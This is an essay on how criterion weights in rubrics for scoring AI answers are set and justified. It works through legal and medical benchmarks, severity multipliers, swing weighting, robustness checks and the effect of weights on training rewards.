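Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a report on legal research tools, gives accuracy 50% of the score, authoritativeness 40% and appropriateness 10%. An authoritative answer cites valid and relevant law, and an appropriate one is easy to follow, free of grammatical errors and ready to send to a client. Vals AI drew up this rubric after considering "prior studies and industry feedback". The rubric resembles at least one earlier scheme, LinksAI, which divides its marks 5, 3 and 2.

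Consulting lawyers is a good way to find out which faults they care about, but it works poorly for setting exact percentage weights, because lawyers who agree that accuracy matters most may still disagree about how many bad citations are as serious as one error of law. Copying the weights from an earlier benchmark doesn't solve this problem if its designers were also guessing.

The percentages can change which of two answers scores higher. Vals AI's graders gave 0 to 3 points each for accuracy and authoritativeness. An answer with faults serious enough to cast doubt on the whole response gets only 1 point for accuracy, but it still scores 67% overall if it gets full marks for everything else. A fully accurate and equally readable answer with no citations scores 60%. A law firm could defend this order, because somebody would have to research the uncited answer from scratch, but a tenant would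 be much better off with the accurate one. The accurate answer would score higher if accuracy had more than 1.5 times the weight of authoritativeness, instead of the 1.25 times it has in Vals AI's scheme.

### What the answer is for

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) argue in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* that the weights should depend on the task. Their rubric for medical answers has seven domains, each scored from 1 to 5, and three sets of weights.

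| Domain | Diagnosis | Patient records over time | Communication and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Reasoning process | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Reasoning about time | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Safety | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Communication | 5% | 5% | 15% |

Factual accuracy gets less weight when the reader is a patient, even though patients are the least able to spot a mistake. But safety rises from 10% to 25%, and that domain covers the errors most likely to hurt someone, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take. Communication rises from 5% to 15%, which leaves 85% of the marks for the other domains.

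Two hypothetical models illustrate how much the choice of profile can matter. Model A is better at diagnosis, and model B is safer and clearer.

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning | Diagnosis | Uncertainty | Safety | Communication | Total, diagnosis profile | Total, communication and safety profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4.25 | 3.60 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.05 | 4.15 |

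Both rankings are defensible, since a hospital might want A to assist its specialists and B to write to its patients. But a developer who saw both totals could publish whichever favoured its own model. Jiang and colleagues therefore want researchers to choose a profile before they see any results, explain the choice, and report the unweighted marks as well. They also record safety-critical errors separately, so a high total cannot offset them.

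Jiang and colleagues describe the three profiles as illustrations and have not validated them. The reasoning supports giving communication more weight for patients than for specialists, but it does not show that the weight should be 15% rather than 10% or 30%.

### Weights written by a language model

A panel of doctors can discuss seven weights, but hardly the 16,702 in *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 2,756 cases on online medical forums. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, turned each physician's advice into criteria and gave every criterion a weight from −10 to 10. The extreme values are for details on which a patient's life could depend.

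Two physicians checked 292 of the criteria, and one approved 96% of them and the other 91%. They judged whether each criterion was accurate and relevant to the case, but not whether it deserved a weight of 10 or 4. The average case has only six criteria, so one poorly chosen weight can decide which answer scores highest.

As with the earlier cough replies, harmless points can outweigh a dangerous error, and even the maximum weight of 10 may not prevent this. If a rubric has four harmless points worth 5 each, a reply that covers all four but omits the honey warning earns 20. A reply that gives the warning but covers only two of the harmless points also earns 20 if the warning is worth 10, and less if the warning has a lower weight.

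The number of criteria in each category also acts as a weight, although nobody chooses it as one. In LiveMedBench, 51% of the criteria concern accuracy, 25% completeness, 9% communication and 7% safety. If the average weight were the same in each category, communication would account for less than a tenth of the score, because the physicians' advice produced few criteria about it.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, doubt that language models can reliably weigh a whole list of criteria at once. They instead ask a model the easier question of which of two criteria matters more for a particular request, presenting every pair in both orders. They treat the weight of the more important criterion as a fixed multiple of the other's, then calculate the weights that best fit all the comparisons. Across six sets of answer pairs, these weights matched the recorded preferences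 better than equal weights or weights that a model assigned directly.

They use a question about the capital of France to show how equal weights can go wrong. A wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing beats a right answer with neither, because it meets two of the three criteria. If correctness counts three times as much as each of the others, the right answer wins by 60% to 40%. But adding a third stylistic criterion that only the wrong answer meets would produce a tie. The comparisons establish which criterion matters more, but the researchers choose the multiple, which needs to be larger when a rubric has many minor criteria. The weights are also meant to reproduce people's preferences, which may include a liking for long or polished answers.

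### NOHARM and the severity of errors

Severity weighting counts an error more heavily the more harm it could do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) applies it to medical advice. The researchers took 100 messages in which doctors at Stanford Health Care had asked a specialist about a patient, and rewrote them so that nobody could identify the patients. The cases cover ten specialties, from allergy to kidney disease. Each case also has ten variants, whose details change the presentation but not the right advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

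Eight language models suggested good and bad ways to handle each case, and physicians condensed the suggestions into 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians then rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should recommend the action, and 3 or less means a doctor should avoid it. Omitting an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is a severe error. The error is moderate if the rating is 8 or 2, and mild if it is 7 or 3. All three physicians had to agree before an error counted as severe. An LLM judge matches each answer to the list of actions, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

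The score combines precision and recall, as DeCE does for legal answers, but weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. The table shows how this ratio affects recall in a hypothetical case that calls for one action with severe consequences if omitted, two with moderate consequences and four with mild ones.

| Multipliers | Answer omits only the severe item | Answer omits all four mild items |
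|---|---|---|
| 1:1:1 | 86% | 43% |
| 1:2:3 | 73% | 64% |
| 1:8:24 | 45% | 91% |

The answer that omits the most important action gets the higher mark on either of the flatter scales, but half the other answer's mark on the 1:8:24 scale.

Wu and colleagues chose the multipliers 1:8:24 without measuring harm. They tried many combinations and looked for a region in which small changes hardly affected the ranking of models. They then took the lowest multipliers for which the rankings under neighbouring combinations had a correlation of 0.95. The ranking therefore does not depend on choosing 24 rather than a number close to it.

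But a stable ranking is no evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The ranking may become stable only because severe errors make up most of the total, so the other multipliers barely matter. To estimate the ratio, researchers would have to ask patients how many mild harms they would accept to avoid a severe one, or compare the lasting injuries and deaths that follow each kind of error.

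Machine translation offers a precedent for weighting errors by severity, but with a much smaller gap between the weights. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error in a translation and label its severity, and a common version counts a major error as five minor ones. Suppose one medical chatbot makes 40 mild errors and two severe ones, while another makes 20 mild and four severe. If a severe error counts five times as much as a mild one, the second chatbot scores better, with 40 penalty points against 50. With NOHARM's multiplier of 24, the first scores better, with 88 against 116. The order changes when the multiplier passes ten. A ratio of five may suit news articles, where a major error usually misleads without injuring anyone, but that doesn't justify using it for drug doses.

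Systems that make errors equally often can also differ in how severe those errors are. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) compared 21 language models on 10,000 factual questions, and judges scored each error on a nine-level scale from harmless slip to outright fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, but DeepSeek's errors were skewed more toward the severe end. Of the 210 pairs of models, 31 had similar error rates but clearly different patterns of severity by the LLM judges' scores, and 85 did by scores based on human ratings. But these patterns depend heavily on the scale. When Wang merged the nine levels into five, the new ranking of models had a correlation of only 0.16 with the original.

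### What NOHARM found

Across 20 recent language models and four clinical search tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, like the missing honey warning, so an accuracy mark that covers only the statements in an answer would miss most of them.

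Some of these omissions may matter less than the label suggests. The judge was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might arrange anyway. A patient could not be expected to fill such gaps, so the strict marking suits advice to the public better than advice to doctors.

The ranking of models hardly changed when Wu and colleagues penalised answers longer than the experts' longest reference, a check on whether rewarding completeness favours long answers. Leaving out whole categories of action, such as counselling or medication, didn't greatly change the ranking either.

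They also ran a randomised trial with 101 physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two with ordinary references but no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with anything they liked. Plans scored modestly higher when physicians had access to AI, but the assisted physicians still scored below the leading models working alone.

The chat records help explain why. GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan. If the physicians had added all its suggestions to their own, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's advice. The physicians may have rejected some suggestions for good reasons, or thought them too obvious to write down. The trial also scored plans against a rubric rather than measuring what happened to patients. NOHARM's score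 does not include clarity, and because every physician used the same chat interface, the trial cannot show whether physicians would have included more of the advice in their plans if the answers had been clearer.

### Swing weighting

Decision analysts often set weights by swing weighting, which makes people say exactly what they are comparing. A person imagines an answer that is at its worst on every criterion and picks the criterion they would most like to raise to its best level. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The person then rates the other swings against it, and each criterion's weight is its share of the total points.

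Suppose a housing adviser does this for advice to tenants. The adviser gives 100 points for replacing a wrong court deadline with the right one, 80 for changing an answer so that nearly all tenants find the deadline when most would have missed it, and 5 for turning clumsy prose into graceful prose. Dividing each score by the total of 185 gives substance 54% of the weight, clarity 43% and polish 3%.

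Now suppose that every chatbot being compared already states the deadline in its first sentence, so that 85% of tenants understand the least clear one and 95% understand the clearest. The adviser might give that smaller swing only 15 points. Clarity's weight then falls to about 13% and substance's rises to 83%, even though the adviser cares just as much as before that tenants understand the advice.

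The claim that accuracy matters more than clarity therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how good and how bad each could be. People probably disagree about clarity partly because they have different ranges in mind. Someone who pictures the difference between a dull answer and an elegant one will give clarity few marks, while someone who pictures a tenant losing a home because the answer buried a deadline will give it many.

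The Vals report shows that a heavily weighted criterion can have little effect on a comparison when scores on it hardly vary. Accuracy made up half of the total score, but it did not separate the three specialist legal products from ChatGPT, because both the products' average and ChatGPT's score were 80%. The legal products led by an average of 6 points on authoritativeness, which had a weight of 40%, and this put them 2.4 points ahead overall. A law firm that knew only the weights would assume that accuracy, rather than citations, had decided the comparison.

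A designer should not respond by stretching every criterion's observed scores to fill the whole scale. The observed range depends on which systems take part, and a narrow range may mean only that graders cannot tell the answers apart. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found a version of this problem in LLM judges that score each criterion numerically. For some criteria, the judge scores answers that meet the criterion far above answers that don't, while for others the gap is small. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by this gap, so a criterion with a gap of 20 counts four times as much as one with a gap of 5 if their official weights are equal.

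Rescaling the scores so that all the gaps are the same size can make the rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues tried it, using the correct labels, the share of groups of answers that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the judge's random errors. It is safer to define the worst and best levels in words before seeing any results, and to check that graders can tell them apart.

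### When different weights change the order

As with the honey answers, changing the weights can reverse the order of two systems only if each scores higher than the other on at least one criterion. In the Vals report, the legal product Counsel Stack had the highest score on all three criteria, and every AI product beat a comparison group of lawyers on all three. Counsel Stack would therefore have come first and the lawyers last under any set of positive weights. The weights could affect only the order of the other three products.

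Ranking by the number of zeros instead of the average score might have helped the lawyers more than any change of weights. They got fewer zeros than the AI products but lost more marks for partly complete answers, which Vals AI attributes to their habit of writing briefly. A firm that cared mainly about avoiding complete failures would have good reason to rank by zeros.

In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people worry too much about exact weights. When higher scores on each indicator go with a better outcome, adding the scores with equal weights often predicts the outcome nearly as well as carefully fitted weights do, and better than an expert's overall impression. One reason is that useful indicators tend to rise and fall together. Allens found that the strengths of AI systems often do too.

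*BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment banking work, gives its criteria weights of 1, 3, 5 or 10, based on professional judgment. It also reports rankings under other scales, including 1, 2, 4 and 6 and the much steeper 1, 9, 25 and 100, and with each category of criteria given triple weight in turn. No model moved by more than one place. Reweighting is also less likely to reverse large differences than small ones. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a small study of Korean writing, essays by four language models stayed ahead of students' essays under every set of weights tested, but the order of the four models varied from one check to another.

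*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) seems at first to offer similar reassurance. It compares single-agent and multi-agent versions of a system that explains health checkups. LLM judges scored 120 answers from each version on seven criteria, each from 0 to 2. Kim and colleagues left out formatting and readability because they considered them matters of presentation. By the main judge's scores, the multi-agent version led by 0.103 under the official weights and by 0.109 under equal weights.

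But the official weights were already nearly equal. Numerical accuracy and medical safety had about 17% each and the other five criteria about 13% each, so the comparison shows little about the effect of substantially different weights. The last row of the table is a harder test, calculated from the marks for each criterion with half the weight on accuracy and half on safety.

| Weights | Lead of the multi-agent version, Gemini judge | Lead of the multi-agent version, Claude judge |
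|---|---|---|
| Official | +0.103 | +0.111 |
| Equal | +0.109 | +0.121 |
| Numerical accuracy and medical safety only | +0.034 | −0.004 |

The lead shrinks by two-thirds with one judge and disappears with the other. Neither judge found a significant difference in accuracy or safety, so the last row is best read as a tie. The multi-agent version won because it was more useful and consistent and answered every part of a question. People who put correctness first would have no reason to prefer it, especially since it cost twice as much to run.

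Dawes's argument is therefore most reliable for comparing whole systems whose scores on different criteria rise together. Individual answers fit it least well, because one dangerous line can appear in an otherwise good answer, as do systems that a developer has tuned for style. Dawes was also writing about predictions that researchers could check against an outcome. Most advice benchmarks have no such outcome, so nobody can tell whether equal weights predict better results for tenants or patients.

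### When the score is also a training reward

A badly chosen weight can mislead a buyer when it is used in a benchmark, but in training it changes what the model writes. Language models often supply the weights for training rewards. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instructs a model to class critical facts and safety checks as essential and style as optional. *Focal Reward* (2026) used GPT-4o to write the starting weights for each training question.

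A small weight on style can have a large effect because some training methods compare several answers to the same question. Suppose a model writes eight answers about a baby's cough and all of them recommend honey. All eight get the same low mark for substance, so style accounts for every difference in their scores, even at only 10% of the weight. Training then rewards the most fluent recommendation of honey. Cutting the weight to 1% may not help, since a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization rescales the differences within each group. Giving style marks only to answers that get a passing mark for substance would solve the problem, because all eight would then get the same reward.

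Fixed weights also keep rewarding what a model already does well. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that shifts weight during training towards the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing. The method sorts criteria into four classes, from nice-to-have to contraindication, and limits the changes to preserve the rubric's priorities. Without a limit like this, a model that had mastered safety but still wrote clumsily would get more and more of its reward for style.

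### What a justified weight should state

Since no method yields a correct number, evaluators should publish enough for readers to judge the number they chose. A benchmark of advice for tenants might include a statement like this invented one:

> These scores are for tenants without a lawyer. An answer that gives the wrong filing deadline fails, because the tenant could lose their home. For the other answers, substance counts for 70% of the score and clarity for 30%. Before we ran the test, ten housing advisers and twenty tenants chose these weights by comparing the worst and best answers on each scale. The top three systems keep their order when the weight on substance is between 60% and 90%. Below 60%, the second system overtakes the first.

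The statement identifies who the answer is for because a lawyer and a tenant need different things from the same answer. It identifies the harm because the number of marks at stake should be related to what the tenant could lose. It explains where the figures came from so that readers can discount them if they think the panel was too small or had the wrong people. An evaluator who guessed should say so, as Jiang and colleagues in effect do by calling their profiles illustrative.

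The last two sentences of the statement take the least work to produce, because the evaluator already has the separate marks and only needs to add them up again with different weights. The alternative weights must differ enough from the official ones to reflect real disagreement, and comparing 17% and 13% with equal shares does not meet that requirement. If the ranking stays the same across the range of weights that reasonable people would defend, the exact figure hardly matters. If it changes, the evaluator should report the weight at which it does, so that a housing charity and a law firm can each see which system suits their readers.
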